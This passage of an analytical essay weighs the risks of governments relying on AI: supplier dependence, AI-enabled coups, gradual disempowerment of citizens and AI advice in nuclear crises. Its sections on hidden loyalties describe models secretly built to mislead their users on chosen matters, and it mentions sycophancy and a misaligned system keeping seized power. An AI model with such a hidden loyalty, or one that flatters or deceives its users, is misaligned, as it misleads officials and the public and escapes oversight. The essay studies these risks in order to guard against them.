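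The claim about records is more promising. Software can store the request, the documents and the answer, so an auditor could later rerun the request with one fact changed, which is impossible with a conversation in a corridor. Gilbert told the podcast AI Pioneers that her team shared its code, evaluations and failures, and in doing so the team set a good example. But governments rarely release what officials ask chatbots, and a log that no outsider can read does little for accountability. A full log also would not show why a model answered as it did. The OECD describes such systems as "black boxes" that even their developers struggle to explain.

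### The cost of delay

Most debate about AI in government concerns the risks of using it, but the OECD also lists "risks of inaction." These are the benefits that governments forgo and the growing gap between their capabilities and those of private firms. In 2023, 70% of the countries in its survey had used AI to improve internal processes, but only 33% had used it to improve the design or implementation of policy.

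Some supporters estimate how much money governments lose by waiting to use AI more. According to a report co-written by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and cited in Political Quarterly, Britain could gain £40 billion a year in public-sector productivity. That figure is a projection, and one reason for caution is that the Department for Business and Trade did not find a productivity gain among its Copilot users.

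A more serious version of the argument concerns power. Vaintrob (2025) warns in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI. She argues that if the gap keeps growing, the government will be unable to respond effectively to threats to humanity's future from advanced AI, and democratic oversight will not keep up with the technological power of other groups. A company whose AI systems could find the weaknesses in a draft regulation overnight, for instance, would have a large advantage over a regulator that needs a month to read the company's reply. The regulator might also learn of a dangerous new system only from the firm that sells it. A government that has held back for years may adopt AI in a rush after a crisis, when it has the least time to test anything.

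Some people who want less regulation share the worry. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for the federal government to track where AI is heading, partly so that it can remove regulations in advance.

The situation has changed somewhat since Vaintrob wrote in April 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that federal adoption has accelerated in recent years, though a few large agencies account for most of the use.

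The argument shows that governments need to understand AI, test it and work at a reasonable speed, but it is less convincing as a case for relying on AI. A regulator that depends on an AI company's model to scrutinise that company works faster but loses some independence. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that *The AI Adoption Gap* should have discussed the risks of its proposals more, starting with dependence on AI systems.

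### A careful adviser or an overworked one

Supporters argue that AI should be compared with the advisers ministers usually get, who are busy with other deadlines. Sceptics who accept much of the case for AI can still say that it compares badly with a careful adviser who knows the department's history, calls the people who will run the scheme and notices when a number looks odd. Supporters reply that such advisers are rare. The RAND researchers likewise say that their AI drafts were a better start for a discussion than a blank page or the status quo.

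The reply is persuasive for a first search of the evidence, where the alternative is often no search at all. It is less persuasive for a decision the size of Transforming Rehabilitation, because a government about to spend £3.7 billion can afford careful advisers. The government had such advisers in that case, but the ministry went ahead despite objections from probation staff. A better review of the evidence would not have helped, because the minister did not want to listen.

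Gilbert describes ministers with mistaken views whom nobody in the room has the standing or the incentive to correct. Supporters might argue that AI could correct them because it has no career to protect. But Marsh's small tests suggest that a chatbot can be an unreliable critic too, because its verdict may depend on who will read it.

A trial could settle much of the debate over whether AI improves the advice officials give. It would randomly assign real requests for advice to three groups of officials. One group would work as usual, another would also have AI, and the third would have no AI but extra help from colleagues that cost as much as the AI. Specialists who did not know which group had written which advice would look for missed evidence, false statements and overlooked flaws, and would later compare the predictions with what happened.

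If the officials with AI did better than those working as usual, the supporters would be right about the overworked adviser. If they also did better than the officials with extra help, the sceptics' best comparison would no longer support them. If they did better than only the officials working as usual, the dispute would be about whether governments will pay for careful advice. Few governments seem to be collecting such evidence. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reports that many AI projects never get past the pilot stage, largely because governments have no good way to measure their impact.

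A cheaper test would use a method from the forecasting companies, which give their systems only the data available before a past event and check what they predict. A ministry could give an AI tool the papers from 2014 and check whether it identifies that reoffending figures arrive too late to be used for payment by results. The ministry would have to make sure that the model had not learned from later texts how the reform ended. It would also need to test the tool on reforms that worked, since a tool that flagged problems with every reform would otherwise pass.

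## The case that reliance moves power away from officials and voters

An AI system could give ministers excellent advice and still leave them with less power. Critics disagree about who would gain that power. Some point to the companies that supply the models, and others to anyone who secretly tampers with one. Still others think nobody in particular would gain it, because institutions could gradually become less responsive to the public without anyone directing the change.

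The worry about suppliers applies to the chatbots that ministries already use. The other worries mostly concern more capable systems that could replace officials, soldiers and workers. Writers often call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people across a wide range of mental tasks.

### Dependence on the supplier

The argument about suppliers has three premises and a conclusion:

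1. A government relies on models from a few companies.
2. Those companies set the price and the terms of use, decide what the models will say, and must obey the government of their home country.
3. The government cannot quickly change supplier or go back to working without AI.
4. The companies and their home governments therefore gain influence over its decisions, although its voters elected neither.

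The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) uses a standard idea from economics, the hold-up problem, to describe the pressure in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. A firm cuts its staff and rebuilds its work around an AI product. The supplier knows the firm can't easily go back, so it raises the price and takes much of what the firm had gained. Carvalho is writing about businesses, but a ministry that has disbanded its team of consultation readers is in a similar position. Its supplier could also ask for something other than money, such as gentler regulation.

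The stakes are higher between states. Carvalho expects the United States to gain a great deal of leverage over other rich democracies if American companies supply much of the world's mental labour. Cutting a country off would then halt much of its work, as a general strike does. The service could also be made worse less openly, and an out-of-favour customer might struggle to prove that anyone had handicapped or misdirected its AI agents.

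Suppliers also influence a model's answers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls early choices about training and rules "foundational imprints", because they leave lasting traces in later models. He mentions reports that some Chinese models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions, in line with Chinese content rules, and that Elon Musk has promoted his company's chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". An official will notice a refusal, but will find it much harder to notice that a model describes rent caps slightly less favourably than every other option.

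The premise about switching suppliers is the most doubtful at present. British officials use AI mostly to summarise and draft, and their departments buy from several firms, so losing one supplier would probably be a nuisance rather than a crisis. Carvalho himself says that the leading companies would have to act together to get the pricing power he describes. A supplier that punished one government would also frighten its other customers, though its home government might order it to do so anyway. Still, suppliers and governments do clash over terms, as in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and Medaglia warns that switching may get harder.

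Governments could avoid much of this dependence by using open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes the numbers that training produced, so a government can run a copy on its own computers. Nobody else can then withdraw that copy, raise its price or change its answers overnight. Switzerland's GovGPT already uses one.

Carvalho takes this reply seriously. He finished the first version of his paper nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 in January 2025 and showed that a strong model could cost far less than people had assumed. If AGI also turned out to be cheap, he writes, companies could no longer threaten to cut anyone off, and every country could have its own system. But he doubts this will happen. The most advanced systems may still need enormous computing power to train or run, and governments may restrict open models for fear that hostile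 states or terrorists will use them to develop weapons. Even if models are cheap, power could pass to the companies that build popular applications on them. Something similar happened with the internet, where Google and Amazon did better than investors had expected network equipment makers to do.

Open-weight models also leave part of the problem in place. The copy on the ministry's server still has any slant its developer gave it, though officials can test it for as long as they like and train it further. The hardware often comes from abroad too. Carvalho lists projects in Denmark, India and Japan as steps towards "sovereign AI", systems that a country owns and controls, yet all three involve the American chipmaker Nvidia. This is a milder form of dependence, because a foreign company that stops selling chips can't easily take back those it has already sold.

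A domestic AI model protects a government better against foreign states than against companies. National law applies to a domestic supplier, but Carvalho expects AI companies to gain influence at home as well. If automation reduces income tax revenue, the government has to raise more money from those companies, and they can bargain over how it spends that money.

He therefore wants competition authorities to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law, which was to limit political as well as economic power. They would measure how much of the economy one person controls, as well as a firm's share of its market. Suppose someone buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion and has it buy 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each. Each of those then buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. That person controls companies worth $300 billion in total but has a claim to only about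 30% of their profits.

A government could also avoid private suppliers by building its own model. But the head of government may then be able to tamper with the advice every official gets from it.

### Hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, says the most likely plotters are leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies are at risk. The argument can be set out in four steps:

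1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse.
2. Advanced AI systems could do the work of those people.
3. Someone with enough access could make such systems loyal to one person, openly or in secret.
4. A seizure of power would then need far fewer accomplices, and fewer people would be in a position to stop it.

The first step in the argument is hard to dispute. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on others, because they need personnel to use military force and civil servants to govern. Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to occupy the building where officials are counting the votes. A general has to pass on the order, officers have to plan the operation, and soldiers have to carry it out. Any of them can refuse, delay or call a newspaper.

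*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a further check on governments. If a government does too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its soldiers and police, those forces may overthrow it or let others do so. Machines that did the same work would have no relatives among those people.

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors for a coup. Leaders of an institution could openly have an AI workforce that obeys only them. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at tasks such as developing weapons, persuading people and hacking. They could use it to gain power until a coup became possible.

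An AI system has a hidden loyalty if someone has deliberately built it to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its users. Such a loyalty could do harm on a much smaller scale than a coup. A finance ministry's AI adviser might write accurate briefings for years and mislead its readers only when a tender involved a particular company. Tests based on ordinary questions could easily miss this.

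One act of tampering could also give every copy of a model the same hidden loyalty, whereas a human conspiracy becomes riskier with each new member, because any of them might talk. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that if many agencies use the same underlying model, it could make harmful decisions on a large scale, and oversight within each agency might not keep up.

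Officials' power to refuse orders also has drawbacks, because they can use it to stall lawful orders as well as to block illegal ones. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments will find AI attractive because an AI they can control does not take bribes, build its own power base or defy authority on principle. That obedience would appeal to a minister trying to carry out an election promise, but also to a president trying to ignore an election.

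The second step of the argument is the weakest. Davidson and colleagues focus on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields critical for seizing power. Armies still consist mainly of people, and using a chatbot to sort letters from the public does not replace anyone who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and such a system might be more dependable than a frightened lieutenant. But someone would have to decide in advance how the system should recognise an illegal order, and others would have to make sure nobody changed those instructions later. The protection would then depend on the few people with access to the system.

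Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Using several providers would also reduce dependence on any one of them, but two providers can inherit the same hidden flaw if they build on the same open-weight model.

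Running a model on government computers would not remove a loyalty it already had. Open weights let outsiders inspect the model's internal workings, but in 2025 Bullock and colleagues described the methods for doing so as still immature, particularly for larger models.

Anyone who used AI to seize power would also be taking a risk. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system might then keep the power for itself. This could deter a careful plotter, but reckless ones might go ahead and leave everyone with a worse problem than a human dictator.

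### Drift that nobody intends

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government could slowly stop serving its people even without a plotter or a hostile supplier. They set out their argument in six claims, which can be shortened to five:

1. States serve their people partly because people vote and protest, and partly because states need people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI systems could replace much of what people contribute, and competition gives states strong reasons to let them.
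3. A state that needs its people less has less reason to serve them, and they have less power to make it do so.
4. The economy and culture would be changing in similar ways, so they could not be relied on to correct the state.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if nobody intended it and each AI system did what its users asked.

Citizens have influence over the state largely because it needs their contributions, a need that is easy to overlook because every state has had it. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens for resources. A state that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that investment in education helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into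 democracies. Even routine tax collection works mainly because most people pay without being forced.

Kulveit and colleagues draw their closest comparison with "rentier states", which live largely on income from oil or other natural resources. Such a state needs less tax from its citizens, who in turn tend to be less engaged in politics, and it can use the resource income to keep the elite and the army loyal. The researchers think taxes on AI profits could have the same effect.

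They expect similar changes in security and law. Automated surveillance could help a government stop protests before they put any pressure on it. AI systems might write and interpret laws so complicated that citizens could not understand them without AI. A landlord, for example, could need an AI system to explain rules on holiday lets that another AI system had written.

At first, people might lose power while their lives improve. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, crime falls, public services improve and people may be richer than before, but they have less and less say in how the state is run. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle even to keep their basic freedoms or meet their basic needs. The usual measures of good government might miss the early stage, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking how complex laws become, how large a role AI plays in making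 policy, and how much democratic procedures still affect the results.

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This could keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. They call this shifting the burden, because the payments solve the economic problem only as long as the state keeps serving its people.

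Norway is a partial counterexample. It was an established democracy when it found large oil reserves and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income from outside the ordinary economy. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed them for none of these roles. Even the richest oil states need people to run their security forces, so they are an imperfect comparison too.

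Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion through economics, but in his version a small elite gains the power. He draws on the theory that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest, which threatened their safety and their factories. If AI and robots ran the factories, elites would have little material interest in public health or education. AI could also make unrest easier to suppress. Carvalho cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology and that the purchases helped to quell it.

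In the most extreme version of Carvalho's scenario, rich families leave the market. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, hires staff and pays taxes. If it converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and ran its household, there would be few sales or wages left to tax. This is far from anything that exists, and Carvalho presents his whole scenario as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

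The two accounts differ on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state that can fund itself from AI profits will need its people less. Carvalho thinks many countries would struggle to tax those profits, because the largest companies would be American and could report them elsewhere. Those governments would still need their citizens' taxes, but citizens who had lost their jobs would have little to pay, so a government might be unable to afford to serve them even if it wanted to.

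One of Carvalho's remedies is sortition, the selection of officials by lot, as in ancient Athens. He suggests choosing some legislators this way so that they share the interests of ordinary people rather than those of an elite close to the AI companies. He argues that it would matter less if they lacked expertise, because AI could supply it. But legislators who relied on AI to understand a bill would be especially vulnerable to a slanted or tampered model, so they would need independent advisers.

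### Too much state or too little

Bullock and colleagues use an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses freedoms, while one that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect rights. The state and society both keep trying to gain power, so the balance needs constant adjustment, and new technology can upset it.

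AI could strengthen the state by making monitoring cheap. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. People often do this and the police mostly ignore it, but American regulators had Tesla recall the software in 2022. If AI enforced every rule this strictly, people would lose the leeway that officials now allow them. One possible benefit, according to Bullock and colleagues, is that lawmakers might have to fix outdated laws that are tolerable only because nobody fully enforces them.

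AI could also concentrate power inside the state. When many officials judge individual cases, a leader who wants different results has to persuade or replace a lot of them, but if one central system decides the cases, the leader may only need to change its settings. Bullock and colleagues conclude that if governments can control such systems but do not deliberately give others a say, very few people will end up making the decisions.

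The opposite danger is that companies, criminals and ordinary citizens adopt AI faster than the state does. They could hide money in complicated structures, create false identities, or produce more activity than regulators can follow. Refusing to use AI is therefore also risky, and Vaintrob gives a similar warning about governments that fall behind.

Bullock and colleagues also expect benefits. American tax authorities audit a high share of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because a simple automated system can handle their returns. These audits disproportionately affect Black single mothers. More capable AI could take account of people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

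The corridor theory is more useful as a warning than as a prediction. It warns of two opposite failures, a despotic state and a collapsing one, but either outcome would fit the theory. Because the right balance differs from country to country, a government cannot use it to work out in advance how much AI would be too much.

### Why people might not stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because society can drift away from human control even while each system does what its users ask. Well-aligned AI advisers might warn people of this, but people might not act on the warning. An honest adviser might tell a defence minister that replacing soldiers with machines will weaken the public's power over the state, but also that a rival country has already done it. The minister would then understand the danger and still have a strong reason to go ahead.

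Warnings would help more where people fail to act because they do not understand the problem or cannot agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Bullock and colleagues also think that AI agents could make agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. However, an AI adviser loyal only to a minister might prioritize threats to the minister over threats to the public.

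Voters could also still remove a government that ignored them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but have less influence on what governments do. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means, and the bodies that supervise those systems might need more AI to do so. Experiments can test how readily officials defer to such advice. Even if the vote is not enough, voters could use it early, while the state still needs them, to insist that humans keep certain jobs in the police, the courts and the army.

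AI might even make voting more effective. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", simulated versions of citizens that could tell the government what those citizens think about far more questions than they have time to consider. They say that if a twin represented someone's interests correctly in 99% of cases, it would seem reasonable to let it stand in when that person lacked the time or knowledge. But if the mistakes all favored the same side, even 1% could decide a close vote. Bullock and colleagues also worry about manipulation and about what citizens lose when they no longer take part themselves.

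Kulveit and colleagues propose legal limits, such as human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on what AI systems may own, but expect them to be mainly stopgaps. The more burdensome a limit is, the greater the temptation to get around it, and if one country gives up the benefits of AI while others do not, it may fall behind them.

Competition between states could work in people's favour, though. Bullock and colleagues point out that free societies have generally done better than others in prosperity, innovation and resilience, so a state that served its people well might outcompete its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would last. Competition rewards whatever makes a state powerful, and until now that has included healthy, educated and willing people. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, a state that spent its money on computing could overtake one that spent it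 on schools.

The disagreement depends on why free societies have done well. If they succeeded mainly by making good use of people's skills, AI could take away their advantage. If they succeeded mainly because elections, courts and a free press expose mistakes, they might keep it, because a government that relied on AI would still make mistakes and need someone willing to point them out. Both explanations are plausible, and it is hard to tell from history which matters more, because every successful state so far has relied on its people's labour.

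Jedlička objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the loss of influence feeds on itself but neglect how people might slow it down. New technology has often led to organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who fought for limits on AI in 2023. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations were. Countries also differ, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb the shock. To him, a loss of influence that is both "global and permanent" therefore seems unlikely.

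This is a good reason to doubt that the drift would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces could make later protests much easier to stop. Strikes also lose their force once an employer no longer needs the strikers. Resistance would have the best chance while states and companies still depended on people, which is also when the danger would be hardest to see. One early sign would be a government that automated a service and then stopped listening to the staff who used to run it, or to the citizens whose cooperation it used to need.

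## The dispute over AI advice in military crises

People would probably lose influence over the state across many years, but a government that misreads a rival in a crisis may have only minutes to notice. Critics expect AI advice to make such mistakes more likely and harder to stop. Others expect it to give leaders better information and calmer advice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, find that very few scholars advocate letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and that even relative optimists see substantial risk in it. The dispute is mostly about using AI for the work before that decision, such as detecting an attack, interpreting it and suggesting a response.

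### How AI advice could make a crisis worse

In the earlier example, a patrol boat has stopped answering near a disputed island. If an AI system combines the radar tracks and intercepts in five minutes instead of an hour, the head of government gains 55 minutes to think. But the other navy may have a similar system. Once each government believes its rival can decide in five minutes, waiting an hour looks dangerous, and both leaders may end up with less time than they had before.

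Armed forces want AI partly for its speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. The American plan for joint command, JADC2, has similar aims. AI matters most in the second of its three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. One of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This could bring AI closer to the information a president would use to decide on a launch, though it doesn't put AI in charge of one.

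Another complaint is that the reasons behind an AI's recommendation are hidden. A minister can ask an intelligence chief why she expects an attack, and can judge the answer partly by her track record. A language model will also give reasons when asked, but these may not be what produced its answer. The political scientists Toni Erskine and Steven Miller have studied what this means for the decision to go to war, as distinct from the use of AI weapons once a war has begun. They worry that opaque advice could weaken the legitimacy of that decision at home and abroad, since a government owes its public and other states an explanation. Officers may also trust a system too readily after seeing it be right a hundred times, because they have had little practice in doubting it. Erskine and Miller worry about this automation bias, as does James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy whom Schwartz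 and Horowitz cite.

AI advice could also make it harder for states to read each other's signals. If a government sends one frigate when it could have sent three, its rival may conclude that it wants to show resolve without starting a fight. This inference assumes that someone chose the number with the rival in mind. If an AI system proposed one frigate because the other two were low on fuel, the rival would see a signal where none was intended. Rivals may also be unable to tell whether an unusual move came from a leader's order, an AI system's suggestion or a fault.

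Two automated systems might also escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. For example, one country's warning system might detect that the rival has fuelled its aircraft, and recommend a higher alert. The rival's system then detects the higher alert and recommends dispersing missile launchers, which the first system treats as a sign of coming war. Neither government planned to attack, but each recommendation is reasonable given the data. European armies mobilised against one another in much this way in July 1914, but that took days, so diplomats had time to try to stop it.

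Johnson worries that computers may act too quickly for people to recognise and correct a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike on a city could not be undone.

Someone could also start such a spiral on purpose by hacking one of the systems. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a 2023 study in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who knew of a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system exploited it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. The players were people, so the games provide little evidence about AI advice. They suggest, however, that a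 nuclear command system with more software, and so perhaps more weaknesses, would tempt an opponent.

There is little direct evidence for the critics' case. In Onderco and Zutt's 2021 survey of 85 experts, a large majority thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation, but this is expert opinion rather than evidence from actual cases. Fujimoto and Benz point to simulations in which language models escalated conflicts, though no real government was taking the models' advice. Liao, who shares the critics' concern, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

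### How it could calm one

New weapons are already shortening the time leaders have to decide, whether or not governments use AI. Schwartz and Horowitz mention hypersonic missiles and nuclear-armed cruise missiles that are hard to detect. A leader who fears that such a weapon could destroy the command system has a reason to strike on the first doubtful warning. AI could help by sorting more sensor data than a team of analysts can in the same few minutes. If it detected a real attack sooner, or recognised a false alarm, the leader would have more time.

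AI might also give leaders more options. A tired staff may offer the prime minister only two, sending aircraft or doing nothing. An AI system could suggest asking a nearby fishing vessel to look for the patrol boat's crew, or mention that the two coastguards have a rescue agreement and a telephone line. A longer list isn't necessarily safer, since it can also include more ways to attack. But a leader who sees only force and humiliation will probably choose force more often than one who sees a third option.

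Supporters also hope AI advice will reduce panic, because software doesn't get frightened or tired. But Chandramouli and Gernand found that describing outcomes as losses can sway a language model, and officers in a crisis tend to describe outcomes that way. A staff's panic may therefore affect the model's answer through the wording of the request, though a fixed format for requests would probably help.

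An AI system could also restrain a leader's impulse. A president who wants to bomb a naval base within the hour may have no adviser in the room who dares to object. The system could describe how the other side would probably respond, list what is still unconfirmed and keep a record that investigators could read later. This works only if the leader has to read the objections and the system doesn't soften them to fit what the leader seems to want, a tendency called sycophancy.

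Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated, AI-based system to respond to a nuclear attack, because leaders might not have time to respond themselves. Cox and Williams are more typical of the optimists. They think AI can strengthen nuclear stability by improving early warning, looking for weaknesses in a country's own command system and checking satellite pictures for breaches of arms agreements, but they insist on keeping a person in every decision to use nuclear weapons.

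Both sides accept that AI can speed up analysis, but they disagree about whether leaders would use the time saved to deliberate or would act sooner. Governments can influence this, for example by requiring a telephone call to the other capital before certain steps, however quickly the analysis arrives. Better warning is a more technical matter, and a simple calculation shows how good a detector would have to be.

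### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. If it raises an alarm, the probability that an attack is under way is only about 1%, though many people would guess that an attack is almost certain.

Over a million such days, an attack would come on 100, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise a false alarm on 1% of the other 999,900 days, or 9,999 times. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or 0.98%, would be real. False alarms dominate because almost all of the days are quiet.

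This figure depends heavily on the rate of false alarms and the starting estimate of the danger, and hardly at all on whether the detector catches the one attack in a hundred that it now misses.

| Chance of an attack that day | False alarms on quiet days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | about 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 99% |

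Engineers would struggle to show that AI had cut false alarms a hundredfold, though such a cut would give the optimists a strong case. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that there is very little real data on nuclear war with which to train such a system. Engineers can count false alarms in quiet periods, but they can infer little from those counts about how a detector would behave in a crisis, when both sides move forces in ways it has never recorded.

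The table also shows that the chance an alarm is real depends heavily on the starting estimate of how likely an attack is. An alarm from the same detector is almost certainly false in a calm week, but it is as likely to be real as false when the chance of an attack that week is 1 in 100. If another AI system has already persuaded a government that its rival is preparing for war, the government will take the next false alarm more seriously.

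A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate and also raises an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from about 1% to about 50%. But two systems that use the same satellite pictures or the same underlying model may make the same mistake, in which case the second alarm adds little evidence. This is a practical reason to keep radar, satellites and human judgement separate instead of feeding everything into one program that gives a single answer.

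### Three Cold War precedents

The Soviet Union tried early versions of several of these ideas. In 1981 its intelligence service, the KGB, began a programme called RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad had to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike first, such as lights burning late in government ministries. A computer model used tens of thousands of weighted pieces of data to calculate Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

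American sources call the program VRYAN. Schwartz and Horowitz, drawing on a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, say that the Soviets mostly gave it information that confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression. In November 1983 NATO, the Western military alliance, rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on higher readiness, and the board suggests that the program's bias contributed to the scare. Historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war.

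RYaN's main flaw was that officers who doubted that an attack was coming still reported the signs Moscow had asked for. Their superiors then received computer calculations that reflected the fears they already had. A modern AI system could reflect a ministry's fears in the same way if the ministry chose its inputs, and its fluent summary might be even more persuasive.

On 26 September 1983, weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Its satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

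Critics of automation cite Petrov to argue that a person must stand between the sensors and the weapons. He knew what a sensible attacker would do, which the system did not take into account. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that automation bias might lead the next officer in his place to simply trust the machine. But a more capable system might have recognised the reflection, compared the satellite report with the radar, and raised no alarm. His case is good evidence for an independent human check but weaker evidence against better software. It also doesn't prove that reporting an attack would have started a war, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do.

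The third precedent, Perimeter, came closest to handing a machine the decision. This Soviet system, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", went into service in the mid-1980s. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion, using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected such signs, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a protected bunker, on the presumption that the leaders were dead.

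Perimeter was therefore only semi-automatic, since one person had to activate it and another had to launch. Its defenders can argue that it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his own death has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But the junior officer would have had to decide with no superior to ask, after a machine had indicated that his government no longer existed.

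### Whether an automated threat is more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government might gain an advantage in a crisis by announcing that it has a system that answers any nuclear attack automatically. Such a system cannot deter anyone if it is kept secret, as it is in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union also kept its nuclear retaliation system, Perimeter, secret.

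This reasoning goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. Schelling compared this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer with orders to launch makes a threat more believable in a similar way, because it will launch regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

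Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he threatens to respond to such an attack by launching at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. Either he keeps control of the launch, or AI systems launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support such an attack.

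The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Everyone read the vague warning and then one of the two nuclear threats. After the vague warning, 35% thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, 56% thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The automated threat raised the average estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points compared with the threat that Putin controlled himself. Of those who read the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other.

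The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and described the automated threat more cautiously. It left out the first version's explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. That statement may have exaggerated the contrast. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer clearly made them less willing to cross the line.

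In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the same questions to 117 members of the British parliament, who read all three versions. On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the threat that Putin controlled and 39.1% after the automated one. The last two estimates are too close to count as different. Even so, the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

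Oddly, the MPs backed down more often when the threat was automated, although they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that giving in to one would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are guesses. The MPs' answers matter more than the public's because MPs are closer to the decision. Their answers suggest that automation would give a government some advantage, but less than the first experiment implies.

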